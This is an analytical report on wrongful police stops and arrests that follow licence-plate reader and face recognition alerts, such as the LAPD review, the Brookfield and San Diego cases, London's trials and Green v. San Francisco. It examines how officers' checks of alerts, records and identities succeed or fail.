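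Some press coverage has used these counts to report an error rate of 32%, which is 161 divided by the sum of 161 and 337. Among alerts that officers recorded as either a recovered stolen car or a car that was not stolen, this is the share that were not stolen. Other denominators give very different results.

| 161 as a share of | Result | Problem with using it as an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 498 alerts with one of the two outcomes | 32% | Leaves out every alert that nobody followed up |
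| 5,911 unique plates | 2.7% | Treats every alert that nobody followed up as correct |
| About 50,180 alerts | 0.3% | Counts one car many times |
| 210.6 million reads | 0.00008% | Includes cameras whose alerts the review could not examine |

None of these figures is the share of alerts that were false. For 4,575 alerts, the recorded outcome was "no action taken", so nobody established whether those cars were stolen. The review also gives no count of misreads. The 32% might be close to the share of stale entries among the cars officers investigated, but that is uncertain because the two counts come from records that the inspector general considered unreliable.

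The software let officers choose only one outcome per alert and recorded "no action taken" if they chose none. Officers in different police cars at the same incident often recorded different outcomes, and the review found 1,182 alerts whose recorded action did not fit what had happened. The counts of 4,575, 1,182, 161 and 337 add up to 6,255, more than the 5,911 plates, so the categories must overlap or count different things. The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did, and recommended a standard way of documenting stops that begin with an alert.

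We also can't learn much about Flock from the 161, because they came from cameras made by another company, Axon. The department did let its Flock contract lapse soon after the review, but Fortune (2026) reports that its stated concern was Flock's data ownership practices, and that it was renegotiating with Flock less than a week later.

### Fifteen stops in Oak Park

The figures from Oak Park, Illinois, cover far fewer cases but include a better count of total stops, because the village's police reported each stop to a citizens' committee. The committee's chair analysed the reports in *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024), a memo urging the village to cancel its contract. Over 21 months, eight cameras scanned more than five million plates, and police made 37 stops. Of the 32 stops for stolen cars, 15 (47%) rested on inaccurate records in the state database.

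The percentage is imprecise because it is based on only 32 stops in Oak Park. If those were a random sample of such stops, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 64%. The memo is also advocacy, but its counts come from the police, and its author had no obvious way to inflate them.

The memo attributes none of the 32 stops to a misread. Oak Park's officers may have compared plates well, or its cameras may have made few mistakes, but either way, all the errors that led to stops were in the record. This is to be expected when officers check the plate before the stop and the record afterwards.

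Other agencies had listed 24 of the 32 cars, and Barnhart argues that Oak Park's police can do little to keep those entries accurate. But they could ask the listing agency whether a car is still wanted before stopping it. This would have prevented only those of the 15 stops where the agency knew that the car was back with its owner. The people stopped by mistake were recorded as Black in every case except one, for which the committee had no information.

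### When one call would have been enough

On 6 August 2026, a Flock camera flagged a car on Interstate 94 near Brookfield, Wisconsin. The alert linked it to a Milwaukee homicide and an armed suspect. CBS 58's *Brookfield police stop vehicle on I-94 after outdated Flock alert* reports that minutes later, officers ordered two people out at gunpoint. The driver, Amber Newell, was not a suspect. FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person* reports that when Brookfield police called Milwaukee police, they learned that Milwaukee no longer needed the car or the people in it. Staff there had failed to remove the alert.

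It was Newell's second such stop. She told the station that Milwaukee police had stopped her earlier, drawn their guns and towed her car. FOX6 News places that stop earlier the same week. CBS 58's *Driver speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged* places it about two weeks earlier and adds that police kept the car until shortly before the Brookfield stop. On either account, Milwaukee police returned the car while their own alert still described it as a homicide suspect's.

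In WTMJ's *Brookfield Police Chief defends his officers actions after high-risk traffic stop* (2026), police chief Christopher Garcia defends the stop as lawful and denies that his officers stopped the "wrong" vehicle, since it was the one in the alert. He is right about the car, because the plate and vehicle both matched the alert, and the officers' rules allowed them to detain people on an unconfirmed hit. Newell's own lawyer told CBS 58 that he understood Brookfield's actions and blamed Milwaukee.

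A single call settled whether the car was still wanted, but it came after officers had handcuffed Newell. Calling first would have meant following a car that might contain an armed killer until Milwaukee answered, and no account gives the time that took. But the officers had some reason to doubt the alert. In the body-camera video described in CBS 58's *'Constant issue'*, one of them calls outdated entries from Milwaukee "a constant issue", and an officer who believes that has good reason to call before drawing a gun.

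The ten-minute rule may not have applied. The national deadlines bind agencies that enter records in NCIC, and the news accounts describe an alert that Milwaukee police had left in the Flock system, with no mention of an NCIC entry. If a department adds a plate directly to a plate reader's list, local arrangements determine whether anyone is on duty to confirm the alert.

In other cases a call might not have worked, because the listing agency may not know what has happened to the car. A rental company may find its own car, or a neighbouring force may recover it, and the force that took the theft report may not hear about it until days later. For a recovered rental car like the one Brian Hofer was driving in 2018, a call helps only if the person who answers knows about the recovery.

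Sometimes an agency learns that a stolen car has been found but doesn't update the record. A Milwaukee woman named Coleman found her stolen car in Madison and, by her account, phoned Milwaukee police, who told her to take it. KVIA reports that Wisconsin's Capitol police then stopped and handcuffed her because the state system still listed the car as stolen. If they had asked Milwaukee police first, the answer would have depended on whether whoever answered knew about her call.

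### When the listing agency is wrong too

A record check would probably have made Kyle Dausman's case in Cherry Hills Village, Colorado, worse, because Gilpin County would have confirmed that the warrant wrongly listing his plate was still active. The local police chief told reporters that his officers "did what they were supposed to do". His department suppressed its own alerts for the truck after two stops, according to Gadget Review, but the statewide entry remained. The county wanted the real suspect's identity before correcting the entry, which was unavailable because of the investigation. This seems unnecessary, since staff could have deleted the wrong plate without knowing the right one.

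A confirmation call checks whether an entry is current. To find Dausman's error, someone would have had to ask where the entry came from and compare it with the evidence behind the warrant.

The June 2026 stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, raises the same problem, but accounts disagree about what went wrong. The headline *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) attributes the stop to a camera error. Tom's Hardware blames a data entry error in Flock's system, and the Institute for Justice lists the case as a "misread issue". Flock executive Joshua Thomas maintained that the software had found exactly what police asked it to find.

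The best evidence is the Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026), by an officer who looked up the entry and then spoke to the carmaker's press fleet manager. Jaguar Land Rover had lost the plate 34 03 DTM during a photo shoot in Los Angeles and reported the loss to the police there, but the number went into that report as 34DTM. The entry was in NCIC as well as in Flock's system, so the error did not start with Flock. The *Incident Report* does not establish whether the company or the police left out the two small digits.

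Flock's software accepts partial matches, so the incomplete entry triggered an alert for the Range Rover. The officer then ran "34DTM" in NCIC, which returned the same five-character entry. Running the Range Rover's full plate number, 34 10 DTM, would have been a better test.

The query result listed the plate as lost, which might have calmed the response. But Feder (2026), the driver, writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* that officers told him it was stolen. Four police cars boxed him in. The car had been parked and empty when the officer found it, so there had been time to make calls. A call to Los Angeles would probably only have confirmed that police there still listed 34DTM as lost. The person who could explain the error worked for the company that owned the plate, and it took Feder several attempts to reach the company on a Sunday.

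The officer advised the company to have Los Angeles correct the entry. In July, police in Nebraska stopped another motoring journalist over a different Jaguar Land Rover plate. Esterdahl writes that a replacement plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before, but nobody had yet fitted it (*Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*, 2026).

### Expiry dates, prompt clearing and vehicle numbers

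An entry with an expiry date stops causing harm even if everyone forgets about it. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General notes that plates added by hand by the city's police officers expire after three days. Plates from the county sheriff have no automatic expiry. According to CBS 58's timeline, a three-day limit would have removed the alert for Newell's car well before the Brookfield stop.

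Short time limits suit entries based on suspicion better than entries for stolen cars. A stolen car can turn up months later, and if its entry had lapsed, no alert would go out. California's state list therefore keeps a stolen car until the agency that entered it removes it, and NCIC deletes records only after a set period. A reasonable compromise would be to require the listing agency to renew each entry at intervals and to drop entries that aren't renewed. This would help with abandoned entries but not with false ones that someone keeps renewing, such as a mistyped plate on a live warrant.

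Removing alerts promptly addresses the source of the problem, and agencies are already required to do it. Under NCIC rules, an agency that fails to remove records promptly can face sanctions, which can end with the FBI cutting it off and deleting its records. That threat did not prevent the cases above. A more useful rule might tie removal to an event that staff cannot miss. If no car could leave a police evidence lot until someone had removed its alert, Newell would have driven home unflagged. Twelve Milwaukee alders wrote to their police chief on 25 August asking for prompt removal of alerts, and for a person to verify an alert before it contributes to a high-risk stop.

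In Illinois, when one police agency recovers a car that another has listed as stolen, it confirms the hit and then adds a "locate" flag to the other agency's entry, so that anyone who later gets a hit can see that police have already found the car. The flag doesn't help when the owner finds the car, as Coleman did.

Comparing vehicle identification numbers (VINs) is the most precise of these checks, because a VIN belongs to one vehicle and thieves cannot swap it as easily as a plate. Dispatchers can often do this before a stop, since a plate's registration record usually includes the registered car's VIN. Under the Illinois manual, they should reject a hit if three or more characters differ, or if one differs and the vehicles are of different types. Comparing VINs in Aurora would have distinguished the Dodge from the motorcycle.

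Checking the VIN is less helpful for the errors in this section. In Plymouth, the Range Rover's VIN was not listed as stolen, but the officers still believed that its plates were stolen. In Nebraska, the officer could not find the VIN in the police database because carmakers' press vehicles have never been sold or registered in the usual way, and his efforts to verify it stretched the stop to about 90 minutes. When police have returned a stolen car to its owner without clearing the entry, the car's VIN still matches the one on the list.

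## Checking the person: from a matching car or face to a suspect

Even when the plate matches and the entry is valid, a car may carry nobody whom police should arrest. This matters most when police search for a car after a crime, rather than waiting for a listed car to pass a camera. In the Institute for Justice's list of mistaken stops, all four entries that mention long jail stays, from 12 days to about a month, concern cars that police had linked to a particular incident. Someone driving a car wrongly listed as stolen can often settle the matter with registration papers, but someone wrongly suspected of a shooting has to show where they were when it happened. One driver in Reidsville, North Carolina, accused of reckless driving because of a Flock picture, says he showed where he had been with a Wendy's receipt.

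### Searching for a kind of car

A full plate and its issuing state identify one vehicle, but Flock's "vehicle signature" searches go by make, model, colour and other visible features, so they can return many. An officer who knows only that a suspect drove a red Alfa Romeo, for example, can search for red Alfa Romeos and see the ones Flock's cameras have photographed.

As an invented example, suppose police know only that a suspect is driving a red Alfa Romeo. There are 60 on the city's roads that afternoon, and cameras photograph 20 of them. Each photographed car has a one-in-60 chance of being the suspect's, and there is a two-in-three chance that the suspect's car isn't in any of the pictures. The software has made no error, and an officer who carefully compares the pictures with the description won't rule out any of the cars, because all 20 are red Alfa Romeos. Only facts that weren't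 used in the search can narrow the group, such as the time of the photograph, a dent or part of the plate.

### San Diego, November 2025

On the day before Thanksgiving, San Diego police answered a call about an attempted carjacking in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. Ten minutes later, officers tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo. The driver fled on the wrong side of the road and reached 100 miles per hour on the motorway before officers lost sight of the car. None of them had a clear view of its plate.

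Twenty-three seconds after the attempted stop, a Flock camera in Old Town, five miles away, photographed a red Alfa Romeo. In police reports obtained by Times of San Diego, a detective who had joined the chase wrote that he recognised the car in the picture by its red paint and black tinted windows. Those features could not distinguish it from similar cars, and police had already been searching partly by colour.

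An officer in Old Town then saw three men get out of the car and go into a cigar lounge. One of them roughly fitted the victim's description of a Hispanic man in his twenties with a goatee, but his hoodie was white and the carjacker's was grey. Officers arrested all three and brought the victim to look at them. The victim picked out a passenger, Hugo Parra, because of "the jacket and the beard" and his skin colour. Police found no weapon in the car, but they took Parra and the driver, Ariel Beltran, to jail.

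The photograph that led police to the men also recorded a time that would have cleared them. To be in both places, the car would have had to travel five miles in 23 seconds, or about 780 miles per hour. Camera clocks can be wrong, but the trip takes three minutes even at 100 miles per hour, and police could easily have tested for an error that large against other cameras. Officers may have overlooked the time because the place seemed right, since the chase had gone north on Interstate 5 toward Old Town.

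Other records could have settled any remaining doubt. 10News' *Two men sue the city of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* reports that, according to the men's lawsuit, a Flock search for Beltran's own plate would have shown that he drove straight from an apartment complex to the lounge. The complex also had surveillance video, and both men had phones with location data. Police had used the camera network to look for a type of car but, according to the lawsuit, did not use it to check the arrested men's story.

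Beltran posted bail the next day and spent several days calling and emailing the detective. Parra could not afford bail. Times of San Diego reports that he spent nearly a month in jail, while 10News reports that he was there until mid-December, which is closer to three weeks. The authorities eventually dropped the charges. The police and the city attorney have declined to comment on the lawsuit, so the claims about what officers failed to check come from one side. The detective's reasoning and the victim's words, however, are in the police reports.

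### Volusia County: near the crash, but not in it

A correct plate match can also mislead if it shows only that a car was nearby. In October 2025, the driver of a Dodge Durango caused a crash on Interstate 4 in Volusia County, Florida, that killed three people. Flock cameras had recorded Lindsey Isaacs' Durango in the area at the time. She spent 13 days in jail on eight felony counts, including vehicular homicide.

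Investigators already had evidence against this theory. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that they had found maroon paint on the struck vehicle, while Isaacs' Durango was black with no visible damage. One witness had described a black Durango, but another remembered a maroon one with a plate beginning 458. Isaacs' plate was RJVN10. AskFlagler reports that the Florida Highway Patrol left the second witness out of its investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case after Isaacs' lawyer produced a time-distance analysis, which tests whether a car could have traveled between known points in the time available. They have since charged another woman, whose plate is 4589XQ.

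Three characters of a plate were enough to rule out the wrong Durango, though they would not have been enough to find the right one. Someone checking a suspect often needs only enough information to rule out a wrong match.

### When software proposes a face

Face recognition software converts a face in a photograph into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored faces to produce a similarity score. A plate either matches a listed plate character for character or doesn't, but two photographs of the same man never match exactly, and photographs of different men can come close. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold score above which the system reports a match.

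Police use face recognition software in two ways. In a live search, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, much as plate readers compare cars with a hot list. In a retrospective search, an investigator submits a picture from a crime scene and the software proposes candidates from a database, such as driving licence photos. If the offender's photo isn't in the database, the best candidate is an innocent person who looks like him.

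In 2018, somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit, and software wrongly matched blurry security footage to Robert Williams' driving-licence photograph. Police put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor picked him out. The contractor had watched the footage but had not seen the theft. In 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and young daughters. The ACLU argues in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that neither the match nor the line-up was reliable, and that the detective misled the judge by omitting information from the warrant application. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that the city agreed in 2024 to pay Williams $300,000. He is one of at least three innocent Black people whom Detroit police have arrested after false face matches.

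CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June 2026, reports over a dozen such arrests in recent years. Like the tally of mistaken car stops, this is a minimum. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes a very serious case, in which US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million.

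### Why a line-up does not corroborate a face match

A line-up is not a fully independent check on a face match, even though the witness doesn't know whom the software proposed. The software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the offender, and the witness also judges by resemblance. The EFF argues that if the software chose the wrong person, the witness will therefore probably pick him too.

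A witness's pick from a line-up can be much weaker evidence when software found the suspect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If the other evidence put the probability of guilt at 50%, the pick raises it to about 86%. Now suppose software found the innocent suspect by searching millions of photographs for a face like the offender's, and witnesses pick such a look-alike 50% of the time. A pick is then only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the probability from 50% to just 55%. A witness's pick adds less as the software gets better at finding look-alikes.

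The victim in San Diego was in a similar position. Police showed him men they had found through a car like the carjacker's. An officer had already noticed that one of the men resembled the carjacker.

### What Detroit now requires

Williams' settlement changed the Detroit police department's rules. Metro Times reports that officers may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or a photo line-up that followed one. According to the ACLU of Michigan, they also may not hold a line-up based on a face match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. A detective must therefore find something like a fingerprint or a phone's location before showing a witness any photographs.

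Officers must also record how they used the software, including the quality of the picture and how many other photographs of the suspect the search failed to identify. If charges follow, prosecutors and defence lawyers can see these records. The count of failures is useful because, if a database holds five pictures of a man and the software picks out only one, the other four suggest that the resemblance has more to do with that picture than with his face.

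The settlement also requires training, including on the software's higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The EFF considers the rules among the strictest in the country, short of a ban.

Rules like these depend on detectives following them. Police in Florence, Kentucky, already treated face matches only as leads, according to the complaint in a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque, so checking a time and a place was enough, as with the photograph in San Diego. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than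 an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the complaint is accurate, so the detective may yet show that he had other evidence.

### London's trials, 2018 and 2019

The best public evidence on how often checkers reject wrong face matches comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex academics observed the last six, often from inside the control room. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) records the outcome of each alert.

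When the software found a match, officers in the control room compared the passer-by's image with the watchlist image and decided whether the match was credible. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to officers in the street, who stopped the person and checked identity documents or fingerprints. These checks used evidence that the software did not have, so they showed which accepted matches were right. The table adds up the alerts from the six trials.

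| Trials | Alerts | Rejected | Accepted | Wrong person | Right person | Lost in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 2018 (two) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Soho, December 2018 (two) | 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 26 | 14 | 8 | 4 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 matches as credible. They stopped 22 people, and 14 of them (64%) were the wrong person.

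By these numbers, officers caught at most 16 of 30 wrong matches, or 53%, and that assumes all 16 matches they rejected were wrong. The true rate is lower if any rejected match was right or if anyone lost in the crowd was not the person on the list. Some rejections may well have been mistakes, because at least twice officers in the control room rejected a match that a colleague found to be right after stopping the person anyway.

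The checkers improved during the trials. They accepted the first seven matches, six of which were wrong, and first rejected one midway through the third trial, when the software had matched a passer-by to a much older woman. The briefings may have encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. Officers heard that an alert was never enough on its own, but also, at one early briefing, that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

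The procedure favoured stopping people. Officers sometimes radioed a description while their colleagues were still discussing the match, and each time, someone tried to stop the person. In the last trial, the policy was to intervene when the control room disagreed about a match. Several officers usually looked at each match, which resembles the two-person check that EU law requires for some face recognition systems, but a second opinion offers no protection if disagreement leads to a stop. Officers in the street also had handheld devices that showed them the matches directly. In the last trial, their decision led to a stop at least five times. Two of those people were wanted, and the control room had already rejected the other three matches.

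A correct face match needs a record check as well. One of the eight people the software identified correctly was no longer wanted but was still on the watchlist, which was out of date.

### The Met's reply and its latest figures

Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police declined to respond to a draft of the study but attacked the findings when they were published. The force's later record is a more persuasive reply. According to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, more than three million faces passed its cameras last year, producing 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. The force has made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024.

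Twelve in three million is a proportion of scans, but the proportion of alerts that were false is also small. Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) gives 2,077 alerts for the year to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives ten false alerts for the same period, or about 0.5%. In the Essex study, only 19% of matches were verifiably correct. The change is real and very large, and it makes review by officers much less important than it was in Romford.

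Officers don't appear to have become much better at spotting errors. Of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six, each for under five minutes, and did not stop the other four. If they left all four alone because they saw that the match was wrong, the catch rate was 40%, no better than the upper bound for the earlier trials. With only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, but nothing in them suggests that human review explains the improvement.

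A stricter threshold probably explains part of it. The trials used a threshold of 0.55, and the Met now typically uses 0.64. Fussey and Murray list the scores for Soho and Romford, where all nine wrong stops followed matches that scored 0.60 or less. A threshold of 0.64 would have prevented all nine, but it would also have missed five of the eight people the software identified correctly. The software may have changed since then, so the scores may not be comparable, but a higher threshold still leaves checkers fewer wrong matches to catch and misses more wanted people.

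The share of false alerts also depends on who walks past. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations, with one false match and no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The trial produced nothing useful even though its error rate, about two false matches per million faces, was lower than the Met's four per million.

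The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) separates confirmed from unconfirmed alerts, because officers cannot verify the identity of someone they never stopped. The figures are the force's own, and some of its classifications rest on judgement. In the first four deployments listed, the force counts all 33 alerts as true, including one unconfirmed alert. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action on 14 alerts. A correct match is therefore often not a reason for arrest, perhaps because some people are on the list only so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order.

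The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met replies that the sample is very small, and that independent testing found the system balanced across ethnic groups at its current thresholds. Ten cases are too few to establish a bias or rule one out.

A stop after a false alert can also last longer than five minutes. South West Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, even though he showed them identity documents, the independent evidence that a person check calls for.

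## When the check is skipped, assumed done or lost between people

Some sound procedures have failed because nobody made the required check, or because the result never reached the people acting on the alert. In London's face recognition trials, by contrast, officers made the required check but often got it wrong. In 2009, San Francisco's police department taught officers that a plate reader alert did not justify a stop by itself. They had to look at the plate to see whether the software had read it correctly, and then confirm that police had listed that number as stolen or wanted. On the night of 30 March, officers confirmed that the number was wanted, but nobody read the whole plate on the car.

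### Green v. City and County of San Francisco

The fullest account is the appeal court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014). At about 11.15 p.m., Denise Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a patrol car with a plate reader. The software misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the hot list.

The photograph was too dark and blurry to read, and Officer Alberto Esparza could not see the plate itself from the patrol car. He and his partner had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the alert in case a nearby colleague could act on it. He described a dark Lexus, read out 5SOW750 and asked whether that plate was wanted. The dispatcher said it was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck. Esparza did not say whether he had checked the plate.

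Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange and saw the Lexus pass. He noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched, and asked Esparza to describe the car again. Then he decided on a high-risk stop. While waiting for backup, he followed Green, and at one point he sat behind her at a red light with a clear view of the plate. He later admitted that if he had read the whole plate, he would have had no grounds to stop her.

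Once backup arrived, at least four officers drew their guns. Kim had Green kneel, which was hard because of her bad knees, and handcuffed her. Officers searched her and the car and found nothing. Kim looked up Green's full plate only after the search, and it belonged to a burgundy Lexus that nobody had reported stolen. Green estimated that the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes and that she spent at least ten of them in handcuffs. The city maintained that the stop was much shorter.

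Kim's glance at three characters was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. When the software misreads one character, the other six still match. If the error is equally likely to fall on any of the seven, someone who reads only the first three will miss it four times in seven. In Green's case, the software misread the fifth character. The characters "5SO" were also not unique to her car, since up to 26,000 plates in the format of a digit, three letters and three digits can begin that way.

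Kim also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a truck. The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch suggested further wrongdoing, because thieves put stolen plates on other vehicles. Some do, but until somebody has read the plate, a misread is probably the more likely explanation. In the earlier example of a million reads, the cameras produced 47 true alerts and 70 misreads. Suppose one in ten of the true alerts came from a plate that a thief had moved to another vehicle. About five mismatches would then come from moved plates and nearly 70 from misreads, so misreads would cause about 93% of mismatches. Even if half of the true alerts involved moved plates, misreads would still cause about 75%.

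### What the court decided

The trial judge ruled for the city without a jury, reasoning that Kim could reasonably assume Esparza had checked the plate because Esparza never indicated otherwise. In May 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. Police officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them, so if Esparza had misread the plate himself and passed on the mistake, Kim would have been entitled to believe him. But Esparza had not told Kim whether he had checked it, and no department policy assigned the check to either the camera crew or the officer making the stop. A jury could therefore find that Kim had no reasonable suspicion, especially since he knew about the truck and had had time to look at the plate.

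The court also held that a jury could find that the stop amounted to an arrest without probable cause and that the officers used excessive force. It did not hold that the stop was unlawful. Green had asked for judgment in her favour on part of her case, but the court refused and left the facts to a jury.

On this reasoning, a spoken "I've checked it" protects the officer who relies on it even when the statement is wrong. That gives departments a good reason to make officers announce their checks, but a weaker reason to make sure the checks are done well. It also matters whom a department makes responsible for checking. The city argued that this was the camera crew's job, but the crew could not read the plate that night, while Kim could have read it at the red light.

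### Toledo, 2024: a mismatch that did not end the stop

Toledo's rules required officers to compare the plate on a suspected stolen car with the one in the Flock alert, according to a lawsuit quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025). Brandon Upchurch filed the suit after officers held him at gunpoint and set a dog on him. He was driving a red Dodge pickup, but the plate in the alert belonged to a Chevrolet Malibu, as the Toledo Police Department confirmed in its briefing, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024* (2024). An officer who knew this could have seen the mismatch without being close enough to read the plate.

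Accounts differ on when the police noticed the error. According to the lawsuit, Officer Adrian Wilson pointed his gun at Upchurch and then radioed for backup, reading out the truck's real plate. From that moment he knew it was the wrong plate, and the dispatcher probably told him the truck was not stolen. He carried on because he "believed that there was something more to the situation". When other officers arrived, he told them Upchurch was not complying and did not mention the plate.

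According to the police report, as described by the local television station WTOL, officers noticed only after the arrest that the plate was bent and angled down and that the camera had misread it. Black Enterprise reports that after Upchurch had asked for medical help, an officer could be heard saying, "Now I know it's not the plate". That fits the police version a little better, but Wilson could have known before the speaker did. The recording of his call for backup would settle the matter.

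If the lawsuit is right, Wilson read the plate to a dispatcher, as Roseville's officers do, and the check gave the right answer. But the stop continued, and his reason changed from the truck's plate to the driver's behaviour, which was partly a response to having a gun pointed at him without explanation. If officers can look for another reason to continue when a check doesn't confirm the alert, the check protects the driver very little.

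The department reprimanded Wilson verbally for failing to verify the plate, which is consistent with either version. An internal investigation cleared the officers over the use of the dog, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*, but the police chief told councillors that he did not think it was a good use of the dog. He also spoke of "a combination of things that went wrong", but the changes he described, as WTOL reported, concerned dogs and not plates. The authorities dropped all charges against Upchurch in August 2024. The city settled for $35,000, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*, so no jury weighed the two accounts.

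Even the plate numbers are in doubt. Atlanta Black Star gives the stolen plate as JLL 7362 and the truck's as JLL 7637, which differ in three digits. A camera misreading a 7 as a 2 would explain only the difference in the last digit. A later swap of the 3 and the 6 in either number could explain the other two.

### Sherwood, 2026: a check on the photograph

In Sherwood, Arkansas, on 11 February 2026, Officer Seth Kinkade received a plate-reader alert for a stolen plate, APX55Y, on a black Chevrolet Tahoe. He wrote in his incident report, published in Carscoops' *Arkansas Police Drew Guns On A Family*, that he had confirmed the plate in the reader's picture and "observed it as Arkansas APX55Y", but the Tahoe's plate was APX55X.

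Kinkade blamed a broken plate frame that had ridden up over the plate. If so, his mistake is easy to understand, because the upper halves of X and Y look alike and the frame would have hidden the lower halves. A careful person might well have read the picture the same way the software did. Looking at the car itself would probably have settled the question, which the picture could not.

Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* gives the order of events. Kinkade ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed him. A second officer did the same to the driver's partner, in front of the children. According to the Institute for Justice, a six-week-old baby was in the back. As the officers walked to the rear of the car, the dispatcher radioed that there was no stolen record for the plate. Kinkade asked, "Are you sure?" Shortly afterwards he read the plate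 properly and told the driver that the stolen one ended in Y.

If APX55Y was on the stolen list, the dispatcher must have looked up something else, most likely the plate on the Tahoe. So somebody probably read the plate correctly and sent it in during the stop. The check that cleared the family was already running when officers handcuffed them, and it finished moments later.

It is hard to tell whether Kinkade broke a rule. The Sherwood Police Department (2026) said officers had received verbal instruction and hands-on training since the first camera went live in January 2023, but in March 2026 it was still finalising its written policy. Kinkade had only just finished his training. Without a written rule, an outsider can't know whether he had learned to read the plate on the car or only the one in the picture. According to WSB-TV, Flock has described its accuracy as the product of its software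 and "mandatory officer visual verification". In Sherwood, that verification depended for three years on what trainers told officers.

### Oakland's million alerts

Esparza passed his alert on because he was busy with a prisoner. Oakland's police have the same problem on a much larger scale, so they leave their stolen-car and stolen-plate notifications switched off. The city's 290 cameras generated 1,099,837 alerts in 2025, according to the police's annual report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026).

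| Reason for the alert | Alerts in 2025 | Per day | What the police do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 1,700 | Notifications switched off |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 91 | Notifications switched off |
| Vehicle linked to a felony | 3,779 | 10 | Tell officers by radio or email and search the area |
| Oakland's own custom lists | 111,587 | 306 | Varies, from a stop to a note in an investigation |
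| Other agencies' custom lists | 330,905 | 907 | Often not told of the outcome |

(The report's text gives 92,326 alerts for felony vehicles, but its totals leave room for only 3,779, a figure that it prints beside the other as if it were for 2024.)

The two kinds of notification that the department switched off would together have produced one every 48 seconds, day and night. The department would like to receive them only in quieter hours, but Flock does not yet offer that.

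Critics point out that one stolen car can set off many alerts as it passes several cameras. Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026) quotes one critic, Bryan Culbertson, as saying that only 3,000 cars were stolen in the period. If that is right, each stolen car produced about 11 stolen-vehicle alerts on average. But most of the volume comes from stolen plates, which set off nearly 19 times as many alerts as stolen cars. Repeat alerts would matter less if the result of a check were saved with the plate number, because a dispatcher who had already found that an alert was false, or that the listing agency no longer wanted the car, would not have to check again at the next camera.

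Oakland's written check is better than most. Its revised order, in force since April 2026, requires officers to confirm an alert through the state's police database, compare the plate by eye, and make sure that the make, model, colour and all other known features of the car match. An officer who followed it would have rejected the alerts for Green's Lexus and Upchurch's truck without having to read every character of the plate. The draft is less clear about the sequence. It introduces the steps that officers must take before a stop, but the next item is about documenting stops, and the steps themselves are missing.

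No department could make such a thorough check every 48 seconds, so switching the alerts off was defensible. Officers won't point a gun at a driver because of an alert they never see, but patrols can no longer use the cameras to find stolen cars as they pass. The department still credits the cameras with 162 arrests in 2025, including 19 for murder or manslaughter. Leaving the alerts on and letting officers check them when they had time would have been worse, because a skipped check would look much like one that found nothing. This happened in Los Angeles, where the software recorded "no action taken" unless an officer chose something else.

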